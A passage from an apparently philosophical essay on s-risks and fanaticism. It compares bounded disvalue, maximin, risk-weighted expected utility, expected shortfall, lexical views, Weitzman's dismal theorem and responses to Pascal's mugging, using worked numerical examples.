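Instead of discounting small probabilities, a theory can avoid fanaticism by limiting how much any outcome counts. If its value function has bounded disvalue, no amount of suffering counts as worse than some fixed limit. A tiny chance of hell then counts for at most a tiny fraction of that limit, however long the hell would last.

### Value and utility

The limit can apply to value or to utility. If value is limited, the world can get only so bad, and past some point another billion tortured people make it hardly any worse. A limit on utility concerns how an agent should choose. Utility is the number that an agent assigns to an outcome and multiplies by its probability, and it need not be proportional to value. An agent can believe that 10^40 years of suffering are ten times as bad as 10^39 and still give the two outcomes almost the same utility.

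Beckstead and Thomas call this second attitude "pure" risk seeking, because the agent accepts gambles that are worse on average for a chance that things turn out well. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* suggests that one way to adopt it is to add up everyone's welfare, apply a bounded increasing function such as the arctangent to the total, and maximise the expected result.

Someone who limits utility but not value can accept every claim about how bad suffering is, but needs a reason not to act fully on those claims. Attitudes to risk may not provide one, because in Buchak's theory they affect how probabilities are weighted rather than utility. Beckstead and Thomas therefore think a limit on utility in that theory looks more like a limit on value.

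Making extra suffering count less and less doesn't prevent fanaticism if the total can still grow without limit. Suppose an agent measures how bad s years of suffering are by the natural logarithm of 1 + s/10^12, which grows very slowly but has no upper limit. A 1 in 10^20 chance of about 10^43,000,000 years would still be as bad as one year of suffering for certain, and Yudkowsky's mugger can easily name a larger number than that.

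### A limit in numbers

A simple function with a limit is

v(s) = −(1 − e^(−s/K))

where s is years of suffering, e is about 2.718 and K sets the scale. Let K be 10^12 years, about 1.6 times the combined lifespans of 8 billion people who each live to 80.

| Years of suffering | v(s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.000000000001 |
| 10^9 | −0.001 |
| 10^12 | −0.63 |
| 5 × 10^12 | −0.993 |
| 10^20 | −1, to 43 million decimal places |

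More suffering is always worse, but the value never reaches −1. For small amounts, the function is almost proportional to the amount of suffering, so a million years count a million times as much as one year, to within one part in two million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10^20 years of suffering has an expected value of −0.001, about the same as 10^9 years of certain suffering. A 1 in 10^20 chance of any amount of suffering counts for no more than 10^-8 years of certain suffering, or a third of a second. In general, a small chance p can't count for more than about p × K years of certain suffering, where K is 10^12 in these examples.

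A limit on how much suffering can count explains how someone could prioritize a 1-in-1,000 risk of 10^20 years of suffering over a 1-in-10^20 risk of 10^37 years, although the expected suffering is equal. Both outcomes are so close to the limit that only their probabilities matter, and the likelier risk counts 10^17 times as much. The agent doesn't need to give the higher probability any extra weight to reach this ranking.

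But the more likely risk also loses most of its weight. It involves 10^17 years of expected suffering, and this agent would accept only about a billion years of certain suffering to remove it. A larger K would restore some of that weight. If K were 10^20 years, the same risk would count for about 6 × 10^16 certain years. But a larger K would also give more weight to remote threats. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger's promise a probability of 10^-16. A threat with that probability can count for at most 53 minutes of certain suffering if K is 10^12 years, but for up to 10,000 years if K is 10^20.

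*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* recommends bounded utility as protection against people who just want to mug you. Kosonen considers this protection incomplete because an agent with bounded utility still places some value on a tiny chance of avoiding the worst outcome. The agent will therefore pay a mugger a little, and may eventually lose everything if the mugger keeps coming back.

### What the limit achieves

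Bounded utility is the orthodox view in decision theory because the standard axioms of expected utility theory require it. Kosonen traces this to an axiom called continuity. If a gamble is worse than a guaranteed headache, and the headache is worse than nothing, continuity requires that a small enough chance of the gamble, and otherwise nothing, be better than the headache. But if suffering can count without limit, we can construct a gamble with infinite expected disvalue, such as a suffering version of the St Petersburg gamble. Even a 10^-100 chance of that gamble is infinitely bad, so no chance of it is small enough to satisfy continuity.

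The function above avoids this problem. In one lottery, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and heads on toss n causes 2^n years of suffering. With K at 10^12 years, this lottery counts for only about as much as 40 years of certain suffering.

The limit doesn't stop an agent from making large sacrifices for small changes in probability. Suppose that hell would last 10^20 years, that its only alternative is a world without suffering, and that an agent can lower the chance of hell by one in a trillion. With K at 10^12 years, this is how much certain suffering the agent would accept to do so:

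| Chance of hell beforehand | Certain suffering the agent would accept |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in 2 | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 years |
| 99.9999% | 1 million years |

When hell is very likely, the certain suffering will probably be added to hell, where it counts for almost nothing. The agent therefore accepts much more of it for the same reduction in the risk of hell. Tarsney makes the corresponding point about good futures. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, a bounded agent may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain.

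Tarsney also considers a version in which utility stops changing beyond some point, so that, for example, every outcome at least as bad as a trillion long, miserable lives has the same utility. This comes much closer to ruling out such sacrifices. But the agent would then be indifferent between a trillion miserable lives for certain and two trillion for certain, which Tarsney does not find at all plausible.

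### Suffering in the past and far away

If the world already contains 5K of suffering, the function is so close to its limit that further suffering counts only e^-5, or 0.67 per cent, as much as it would in a world with none.

The suffering of farmed land animals alone could bring the world to that point. If farmers kill 70 billion of these animals a year and each has suffered for seven weeks, that adds almost 10^10 years of suffering annually. At that rate, the total would reach 5K in about five centuries.

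With this particular function, a known background of suffering shrinks the disvalue of all further suffering by the same factor. This never changes which of two gambles is better when only suffering is at stake, but it does change how suffering compares with other things. Suppose a government would accept 10 years of suffering to create a national park, whose value doesn't depend on the past. If historians then discovered that the past held 5K of suffering, the government should be willing to accept nearly 1,500 years for the same park.

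Other bounded functions don't have this property. With −s/(s + K), an agent would prefer an even chance of 10 trillion years of suffering to 2 trillion for certain (−0.455 against −0.667). If 9 trillion years of suffering had already occurred in another galaxy, the agent would instead prefer the certain 2 trillion (−0.917 against −0.925).

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) raised a similar objection to the view that we should maximise the average quality of all lives ever lived. On that view, whether to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, but "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant" to that decision. Egyptology seems just as irrelevant to how much we should give up to relieve pain today.

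One reply is to apply the limit only to the difference our own choices make. But then the result depends on how we divide up our choices. Suffering of 5K counts for 0.993 if an agent causes it all at once, but for about 5 in total if the agent causes it in a thousand equal instalments and judges each one separately.

### Lingering doubt

Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent who adopts a limit can still choose options that are very unlikely to help. In their "lingering doubt" case, people live in a utopia, and seemingly reliable records describe an equally good past. Historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

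If goodness has an upper limit, the second policy can be better. A world with such a splendid past is already close to the limit, so extra benefits add almost no value. They add much more in the unlikely case that the past was mediocre.

The same thing happens in reverse with suffering. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the past held 30K of suffering and a 0.1 per cent chance that it held almost none. One policy prevents a million years of suffering if the past was terrible, and another prevents a single year if it was not. With the exponential function, the second policy counts about 10,000 times as much, even though it has only a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing anything.

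Doubts about which animals can suffer could have this effect. If insects suffer, the world may well have already contained far more suffering than 30K, so anything we do for them now would count for almost nothing. An agent unsure about insects would then act almost as if they felt nothing, because there would be much left to gain only if that were true.

### Gambling with hell

An upper limit on happiness makes people too cautious about very good outcomes, while a limit on suffering makes them reckless about very bad ones. With K at 10^12 years, an agent would choose a 63 per cent chance of 10^50 years of suffering over a trillion years for certain. Small differences elsewhere can also decide the choice:

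| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10^14 years of suffering | 2 seconds of suffering |
| Option 2 | 10^80 years of suffering | 1 second of suffering |

The agent chooses Option 2 because one second counts for 3 × 10^-20, while the difference between 10^14 and 10^80 years counts for 4 × 10^-44. In Kosonen's version of the case, the chance of one extra lollipop makes up for an equal chance of an enormous number of additional unhappy lives.

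The same attitude protects the agent from Beckstead and Thomas's devil, who offers to shorten the agent's possible suffering in exchange for a slightly higher probability of it. The agent refuses each trade that would still leave 10^13 years or more of suffering. It therefore refuses the first 49,987 of the 50,000 trades and almost certainly never suffers.

Beckstead and Thomas are nevertheless especially sceptical of a lower limit on value. An extra year of bad life doesn't seem to matter less because there have already been many such years. The usual theories of value don't imply a limit either. Utilitarians think that helping a thousand people does a thousand times as much good as helping one, and a theory can add concern for equality or for the worst off without capping the total.

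Parfit compares two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years each, and in the other, ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. The second holds nearly a million times as much suffering. Anyone who denies that this makes it worse must say that extra suffering eventually stops mattering. Parfit finds that very implausible and insists that one more person's extreme agony is always just as bad, however many others are suffering.

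With K at 10^12 years, the function still ranks these two hells correctly, since the larger one contains only about 500 million years of suffering. If both had a trillion times as many people, the function would rate them almost equally. Someone who limits only utility can agree with Parfit about how much worse the larger hell is, but must then defend choosing as if the difference were negligible.

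### Worse for everyone

Kosonen shows that bounded theories can recommend an option that is better for no one and worse for some people. Suppose that either a trillion people each suffer for 10 years, or a single coin toss decides whether they each suffer for 30 years or not at all. The coin toss gives each person an average of 15 years of suffering, so it is worse for all of them if everyone wants to minimise their own expected suffering.

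But the certain option adds up to 10^13 years of suffering, which has a value of almost exactly −1, while the coin toss has an expected value of −0.5. An agent who applies the function to total suffering therefore tosses the coin.

One might reply that each person should also be willing to gamble with their own suffering, but Kosonen has an argument that doesn't depend on people's attitudes to risk. In it, Alice can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower her well-being by the same amount, and nobody else is affected.

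- If the gamble is at least as good overall as doing nothing, whatever the total well-being of everyone else, then each equal step up in the total must add at least as much utility as the step before. Utility then has no upper limit.
- If doing nothing is always at least as good, then each equal step down must subtract at least as much as the one before. Utility then has no lower limit.

If a theory gives utility both an upper and a lower limit, then whichever option is better for Alice, the theory will rank it as worse overall at some level of background well-being. For instance, the gamble may be better for Alice if she is miserable in a happy world, yet the theory implies that she should do nothing.

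Discounting small probabilities can also make an option better for each person but worse overall, so this problem isn't a reason to prefer discounting to a limit on how much suffering can count. In Kosonen's case of celebratory gunfire, each person can ignore their own tiny risk, yet the shot will probably injure someone. A theory based on average well-being can avoid the problem if there is a limit to how well or badly one life can go. But Parfit notes that averaging makes a hell with ten people worse than a hell with ten million if each of the ten suffers for one day longer.

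### Limiting happiness but not suffering

Perhaps only the value of happiness should have a limit. Once billions of people lead wonderful lives, it may not seem urgent to create billions more, but every additional person in agony seems to matter as much as the first. Some people think a couple has no moral reason to have a child merely because the child would be happy.

A limit on how much good things can count can also have a purpose unrelated to probability. Nojoumian's *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians* combines priority for the worse off with an upper limit on the moral significance of benefits, so that benefits to different people add up in some cases but not others.

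Parfit considered an upper limit on the value of having more happy people in any given period as a way to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any large population with an excellent quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. With such a limit, extra numbers can't always make up for a lower quality of life. But Parfit found no plausible way to limit the badness of suffering, so the resulting theory treated happiness and suffering differently.

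Even excellent lives contain some intense suffering. If extra happiness adds nothing and extra suffering always makes things worse, then a large enough population with far better lives than ours would be worse than ten billion people who live as we do. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. To avoid it, he proposed that extra suffering makes the outcome worse only if it occurs in a life that isn't worth living, or if it happens to someone who would have existed anyway.

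That still left what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose nearly everyone in the future has an excellent life, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. Suppose also that the good lives in any one century can add at most 100 units of value, that ten billion of them are enough to reach this limit, and that each wretched life subtracts one unit.

| | Good lives | Wretched lives | Total |
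|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people in each of 1,000 centuries | 100,000 | −1,000 | 99,000 |
| The same 10 trillion people in one century | 100 | −1,000 | −900 |

Parfit could not believe that the first future is very good and the second very bad when they contain exactly the same lives and differ only in when people live them.

A single limit for all of history would remove the dependence on timing, since both futures would then total −900. But every century of nearly perfect life after the first would make history worse, because its ten billion happy people would add nothing and its one wretched person would subtract a unit.

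Parfit concluded that there can't be a limit on how much happiness can count, because there can't plausibly be one for suffering and we must treat the two alike in this respect. He kept this view in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), where he accepts some asymmetries between happiness and suffering but denies that the value of extra good lives could diminish while the badness of extra bad lives does not.

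### The return of negative fanaticism

Anyone who limits happiness but not suffering is also a full negative fanatic, assuming they maximise expected value. Let G be the most that all possible good things can be worth, measured in the years of suffering they could outweigh. A prospect that brings s years of suffering with probability p, and otherwise the best possible future, has an expected value of at most

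(1 − p)G − ps

The expected value, (1 − p)G − ps, is below zero whenever s is greater than (1 − p)G/p. If paradise would last G = 10^12 years and the probability of hell is p = 1 in 10^20, a hell lasting s = 10^32 years is enough. A practically guaranteed paradise would then be worse than an empty world because of a 1 in 10^20 chance of hell.

A fanatic who sets no limit on how much good or suffering can count could at least weigh a tiny chance of an even greater paradise against the tiny chance of hell. If only good is capped, at G, no paradise can offset a tiny chance of a bad enough hell, because even a certain paradise is worth at most G.

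### Four combinations

The four ways of combining these limits differ in how they treat someone who threatens suffering or promises happiness with a tiny probability of delivering it:

| Limit on happiness | Limit on suffering | A big enough threat works | A big enough promise works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |

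Here a threat or promise "works" if raising the stakes can outweigh any modest certain cost, however small the probability.

The best argument for having neither limit is that every life counts in full, wherever and whenever someone lives it. Someone who accepts this view doesn't need to know what happened in ancient Egypt or distant galaxies to decide how much a day of pain matters. Supporters can also argue that our intuitions about enormous numbers and tiny probabilities are unreliable, so fanaticism may be easier to accept than indifference to a billion more victims.

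Someone who wants both limits can place them on utility rather than value, and make K large enough that they have almost no effect on ordinary decisions. Such a person satisfies the standard axioms and can take a 1-in-1,000 risk of hell very seriously without giving in to the mugger. The strange verdicts mostly arise when the stakes are comparable to K or larger, and every known theory has some at that scale. The main difficulty is that existing suffering may be on that scale.

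A limit on how much suffering can count, with no limit for happiness, is the hardest combination to defend, because a limit seems least plausible for suffering. The best argument for it is the practical one that a threatener who knows about the limit has little to gain by threatening ever more suffering, while the agent can still pursue enormous benefits. But the agent is still vulnerable to Bostrom's mugger, who promises happy days instead of threatening anyone.

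People who limit how much happiness can count, but not suffering, can argue that nobody suffers when happy people never exist, whereas each additional torture victim has just as strong a complaint however many others there are. They have a strong reason to put s-risks first, and if an s-risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, that reason doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. But the limit on happiness doesn't let them dismiss an s-risk with a chance of 1 in 10^20. To do that, they would need another rule, such as probability discounting.

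## Judging options by their worst case

Discounting small probabilities and limiting disvalue both make a small chance of hell count for less, but other rules make it count for more by giving extra weight to the worst possible outcome. The simplest of these is maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

### Wald and Rawls

Maximin comes from statistics. Abraham Wald defined it in a 1939 paper, according to MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald*. Statisticians call the rule minimax because they count losses rather than gains. Under Wald's rule, a statistician who doesn't know which hypothesis about the world is true calculates the expected loss of each procedure under each hypothesis, then picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald used probabilities within each hypothesis but didn't assign them to the hypotheses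 themselves.

John Rawls brought the rule into political philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they would want guaranteed liberties and a minimum income, because the worst position could be far worse in a society that only maximised total or average happiness.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls set three conditions for using maximin:

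1. People have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The maximin option guarantees them something they can live with, so they care relatively little about doing better.
3. Every other option has possible outcomes that they could not accept.

Rawls later said that the first condition plays only a minor role. It also mattered that nobody could repeat or undo the choice.

Rawls denied that maximin is a good general rule, and gave a counterexample. Suppose one lottery pays either nothing or a million dollars, and another pays either a millionth of a dollar or one dollar. Someone who follows maximin takes the second. The economist John Harsanyi rejected the rule even for the choice Rawls imagined, arguing that people with no information should assume they are equally likely to end up in any position and choose the highest average utility.

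S-risks meet only some of Rawls's conditions for judging options by their worst case. Nobody could accept a hell, and estimates of its probability are unreliable. But the second condition requires an option that rules out hell without too great a sacrifice, and nobody has one.

### Nine billion years for certain

Consider two options:

- Option A has a 1 in 10^30 chance of 10 billion years of suffering, and otherwise causes none.
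- Option B causes 9 billion years of suffering for certain.

The expected suffering under A is 10^-20 years, or less than a trillionth of a second. Yet someone who follows maximin picks B, because its worst case is 9 billion years of suffering and A's is 10 billion.

A fanatic who maximises expected value would pick A, and would switch to B only if the suffering in A lasted more than 9 × 10^39 years. Under maximin, B is better as soon as the suffering in A lasts more than 9 billion years. Maximin is therefore an extreme form of negative fanaticism, in which the stakes don't have to grow as the probability shrinks.

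Even so, maximin gives people almost no reason to work on s-risks. Suppose a project would cut the chance of hell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Hell is still possible, so the worst outcome is unchanged and maximin gives the project no credit. If the project also causes everyone a second of discomfort, maximin ranks it below doing nothing. Lowering the chance of hell helps only if it falls to zero. And if suffering could always be worse, there is no worst outcome to compare.

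People who put worst cases first because of tail dominance don't need maximin. They multiply severity by probability, so their argument would weaken if the worst cases turned out to be a thousand times less likely than they thought, while a maximin ranking of the options would stay the same.

### Between expected value and maximin

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for milder caution. It uses a function R, which turns the probability of doing at least this well into a weight. R(0) is 0, R(1) is 1, and R rises in between. For a chance p of s years of suffering, and otherwise none, the formula is:

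risk-weighted value = −[1 − R(1 − p)] × s

If R(x) = x, the theory gives ordinary expected value. If R(x) = x^1.5, which represents moderate caution, a small chance of suffering is weighted at about 1.5 times its probability, whether that probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10^20. The theory also permits steeper functions. If R(x) = 1 − √(1 − x), the weight is the square root of the probability, so a 1 in 10^20 chance counts as if it were 1 in 10 billion.

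Banks use a rule called expected shortfall, which averages the results over a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1 per cent by probability. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024) explains that the Basel III banking rules adopted it in place of Value at Risk, which measures only where the worst cases begin. If a bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss and otherwise breaks even, its 1 per cent Value at Risk is zero, whether the loss would be a million dollars or a trillion.

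Expected shortfall is almost the reverse of tail discounting, because it keeps only the bad extreme that a tail discounter removes. If it covers the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, a 1 in 1,000 chance of hell makes up a tenth of that 1 per cent and counts a tenth as much as a certain hell, while any chance of 1 per cent or more counts as much as a certainty.

Herdegen and colleagues found a weakness in this rule. If a prospect carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of hell and otherwise leads to paradise, its worst 1 per cent is one part hell and nine parts paradise. The average of that 1 per cent is positive if paradise is more than a ninth as good as hell is bad, and it stays positive if paradise becomes a million times better and hell a million times worse. The problem disappears for prospects that contain only losses, which is how someone who counts only suffering sees every prospect.

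Someone who can't settle on one probability can take a range of plausible figures and judge each option by the figure that makes it look worst. If estimates of a risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this person uses 1 in 100. For a risk of about 1 in 10^20, there is so little evidence that the estimates might run from 1 in 10^30 to 1 in 10^10. This person would then use 1 in 10^10, which is ten billion times the middle figure. Under this rule, poor evidence makes a danger count for more, whereas Lewis would lower a poorly supported estimate. If the range includes every probability up to 1, the rule becomes maximin.

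This kind of caution can also discourage prevention. If a project would reduce a risk by between nothing and a tenth, someone this cautious assumes it would do nothing and refuses to pay for it.

Here are the two invented risks with equal expected suffering again. The table shows how many years of certain suffering would be equally bad under each rule, using the ranges above for the worst plausible probability:

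| Rule | 1 in 1,000 chance of 10^20 years | 1 in 10^20 chance of 10^37 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10^17 | 10^17 |
| Risk-weighted, R(x) = x^1.5 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Risk-weighted, R(x) = 1 − √(1 − x) | 3 × 10^18 | 10^27 |
| Average of the worst 1 per cent | 10^19 | 10^19 |
| Worst plausible probability | 10^18 | 10^27 |
| Maximin | 10^20 | 10^37 |

Moderate risk-weighting and expected shortfall rank the two risks equally, while the steeper rules rank the remote one far higher. None of these rules prevents fanaticism, since each gives the 1 in 10^20 chance some positive weight.

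### Caution about very good futures

Moderate risk-weighting can still reverse a decision when good outcomes count too. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a fund that lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes every other future proportionally more likely. Value is in years of extremely happy life, and the last column uses R(x) = x^1.5:

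| Future | Value | Chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Supporting the fund has an expected value of about a billion very happy years. With the risk-weighting, it is worse than doing nothing, and hastening a painless extinction would be better than either. Yet this much caution is not unusual. A birdwatcher with the same risk-weighting would give up an even chance of seeing 100 new species for a guarantee of seeing 36.

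The verdict reverses because the happy future gets a weight of only about a three-hundredth of its probability. The miserable future's weight is just 1.5 times its probability, so the reversal doesn't come from an obsession with the worst case. Someone who counts only suffering has no good futures to discount, so moderate risk-weighting changes much less for them.

Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion, and expects many readers to reject one of the other premises because of it. But Pettigrew thinks we should give extra weight to cautious people when we choose for others. For example, the leader of eight climbers roped together should turn back if three of them would not accept the danger ahead. Buchak goes further and says we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk whenever we don't know someone's own. Pettigrew finds this too strong, because a one-in-a-million chance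 that someone would refuse a risk shouldn't decide whether we take it for them.

Neither principle is easy to apply to the far future. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that there is no known acceptable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when our choices affect who will exist. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that even strong risk aversion might favour reducing future dangers directly. A project that shifted probability from the miserable future to a mediocre one would be an improvement under expected value, risk-weighting and expected shortfall.

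### Suffering that no lesser harm outweighs

Philosophers call a ranking lexical when the first criterion decides the order and later ones only break ties, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Rawls ranked principles of justice this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so that a society may restrict basic liberties only to protect liberty itself. On a lexical view of suffering, some suffering is so extreme that any amount of it is worse than any amount of lesser harm. For example, a minute of torture might be worse than any number of headaches.

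The simplest way to apply this to risk is to compare expected extreme suffering first and use lesser harms only to break ties. By this rule, a 1 in 10^30 chance of one minute of torture is worse than a certainty of 9 billion years of headaches. But between two risks of extreme suffering, the rule is the same as comparing expected value, so the two invented risks are still tied.

Almost everything we do slightly changes the chance of extreme suffering. Driving to a pharmacy for headache pills carries a small chance of burning to death in a crash, so judging options by their worst case seems to imply that one should put up with the headache.

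A defender can reply that headaches also affect that chance, since people in pain make more mistakes at work and on the road, so relieving ordinary pain may often be justified. But on this view a headache would matter only because of what it might lead to, which is hard to believe.

A better reply separates outcomes from risks. The claim that torture is worse than any number of headaches is about certain outcomes, so it leaves open how much a small chance of torture should count. The defender can discount small probabilities and so ignore the crash, but then has to accept the problems with probability thresholds.

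A view can even keep the lexical ranking of outcomes and maximise expected utility. Suppose all headaches together can never count for more than 1 unit, and each minute of torture counts for 2. A minute of torture is then worse than any number of headaches, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of it counts for only 0.002, and enough headaches can outweigh that. This requires a limit on how much lesser suffering can count, which raises the usual difficulty about suffering that has already happened. The view is also still fanatical about large amounts of torture, because a 1 in 10^30 chance of 10^30 minutes of torture counts for 2 units, more than all possible headaches.

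### Infinite suffering

Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic about finite suffering must also be a fanatic about eternal suffering. Such a fanatic prefers a billion years of certain suffering to a 1 in 10^30 chance of suffering for some much longer but finite period. Eternal suffering is worse than suffering for any finite period, so the fanatic must also prefer the billion years to a 1 in 10^30 chance of eternal suffering.

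Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession". A fanatic will drop a concern with finite stakes if its probability falls far enough, but will drop one with infinite stakes only if the outcome is proved impossible.

As in Pascal's wager, a 1 in 1,000 chance of eternal suffering and a 1 in 10^20 chance have the same infinitely negative expected value. One repair is to compare the probabilities of infinite suffering first and consider finite suffering only when those probabilities are equal. This makes the 1 in 1,000 chance much worse, as it should be, but the rule is lexical, so even 10^37 years of suffering would matter only as a tie-breaker.

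Beckstead and Thomas are unsure how much infinity obsession would change ordinary decisions, but they think it would greatly change our reasons for them. For instance, we might still treat a patient's pain, but our reason would be that treating it makes eternal suffering slightly less likely.

Bounded disvalue avoids the obsession, because eternal suffering then counts for no more than the limit. A tail discounter can avoid it by ignoring eternal suffering, but only if the probability of that suffering is below the threshold.

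### The dismal theorem

Finite harms can also produce an infinite expected loss. Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which this is true of society's losses from unlikely catastrophes. He concluded in 2009 that anyone who leaves the extreme cases out of a cost-benefit analysis of climate change has to justify doing so.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simplified model to identify which assumptions make the expected loss from a collapse in consumption infinite. As consumption approaches zero, the harm grows at a rate that depends on society's risk aversion, α, while the probability shrinks at a rate that depends on a Pareto index, a. If α is 3, an outcome with a tenth of the consumption is 100 times as bad. If a is also 3, that outcome is 1,000 times as rare, so each further tenfold drop in consumption adds a tenth as much expected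 harm as the one before, and the total is finite. If a is 1 instead, the outcome is only 10 times as rare, so each drop adds ten times as much expected harm as the one before, and the total is infinite. In general, the expected loss is finite only if α is less than a + 1.

The theorem therefore holds only if harm grows without limit and the tail is fat, meaning that the probability of greater harm falls too slowly to offset that growth. Weitzman derived the fat tail by assuming that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has no upper limit and that we learn about it only from samples.

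Nordhaus doubts both assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting us is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12 °C. The tail of economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 has a Pareto index of about 4.2, or 2.4 for the very worst collapses. At an index of 3, the expected loss is infinite only if α is at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than normally observed. This evidence is limited because no global collapse occurred in those years and samples tend to miss the rarest events.

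Setting a limit makes the expected loss finite, but the loss may still depend heavily on where the limit is. If α is 3 and the index is 1, reducing the lowest possible consumption from a thousandth of today's level to a millionth multiplies the expected loss by about 1,000.

Even an infinite expected loss isn't enough to choose a policy, because the choice depends on how much each policy changes the tail of the loss distribution. Nordhaus points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they would add to the expected loss under every policy without giving us a reason to prefer one policy over another.

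Nordhaus illustrates a test with earthquakes. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance per year, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then include earthquakes with a 0.1 per cent chance, a 0.01 per cent chance and so on. If the distance soon stops changing much, they can stop adding rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance. Nordhaus found no convincing evidence that climate policy is like the second case, but still recommended close attention to extreme events.

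People choosing between projects to reduce s-risks could do the same. If one project is best when they consider only hells with a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, and is still best when they include those with a chance of 1 in a billion or 1 in 10^20, they can support it without deciding whether fanaticism is true. If the best project keeps changing as they include less likely hells, their choice depends on where they set the cutoff, and they need a reason for setting it there.

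## Exploiting agents that weigh, or ignore, tiny probabilities

If an agent ignores no probability and sets no limit on how bad suffering can be, anyone can take its money by claiming that enough suffering is at stake. Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff protects the agent from such claims, but makes it exploitable by a swindler who knows where the cutoff is.

### How fast credibility has to fall

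Suppose a stranger threatens to make N people suffer unless the agent pays, as in Pascal's mugging. Let c be the cost of paying, measured in victims, and let p(N) be the amount by which paying lowers the probability that the N people suffer. An agent who minimises expected suffering pays whenever

N × p(N) > c

What happens as the stranger raises N depends on how quickly p(N) shrinks. The table shows the expected number of victims that paying would spare:

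| How p(N) changes | N = 10^6 | N = 10^20 | N = 10^40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10^-9 | 0.001 | 10^11 | 10^31 |
| Falls with the square root of N (10^-9/√N) | 10^-6 | 10 | 10^11 |
| Falls in proportion to N (10^-9/N) | 10^-9 | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |

In the first two rows, the stranger can get the money by raising the number far enough. In the last row, a bigger number doesn't help him, and the agent keeps its money unless the money is worth less than a billionth as much as sparing one victim. So the agent needs a reason for its probabilities to fall at least as fast as 1/N, or something else that offsets the threat.

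### Making larger claims less credible

In Bostrom's story, Pascal makes the mistake of naming a probability before he hears what the mugger promises. The philosopher Peter Baumann (not Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks) describes a game in *Counting on numbers* (2009). You name a number n, then I name a number m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. I can always win by naming a number larger than yours. Baumann thinks Pascal's probability should depend on how much the mugger promises.

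*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue to test this idea. Its Pascal puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000). The offer is then worth less than a tenth of a second of expected bliss, however many days the mugger promises.

The mugger replies that he has a boss, and that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues silently promise Pascal the same. Pascal gives this story a chance of only 1 in 10^18, but that is enough to make a promise of 100 days worth about 115,000 expected days. Pascal could instead make his probabilities fall exponentially as the promises grow, but he has no answer when the mugger asks what justifies the new formula, apart from a wish to keep the wallet.

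The economist Robin Hanson has suggested one. If the fate of N people depends on a single person's decision, at most one of those N people can be the decider. Someone who knows nothing else about their position should therefore put their chance of being the decider at roughly 1 in N. This "leverage penalty" cancels the size of the claim. It applies to the total number of people affected, so bringing in the mugger's colleagues doesn't avoid it.

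In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky worries that an agent with such a penalty could never learn that it was wrong. In his example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of people, a number with 10^100 zeros. When the agent refuses, the mugger opens a burning gap in the sky. The agent still refuses, because it would need about 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome odds of one in a googolplex. It will always find it more likely that its own neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the experience. A few days later, the agent has to reject a colleague's simple and well-supported theory of dark energy because, if the theory were true, our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

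Hanson's reasoning needn't lead to this refusal. Since the penalty cancels the number of people, the offer matters in proportion to the evidence for it. If the mugger shows the agent something a million times more likely to happen if he is telling the truth than if he isn't, the offer counts for a million times as much, however many lives he mentions. With enough evidence the agent pays, though it may still think the claim is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind odd but knows of no better starting point than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty.

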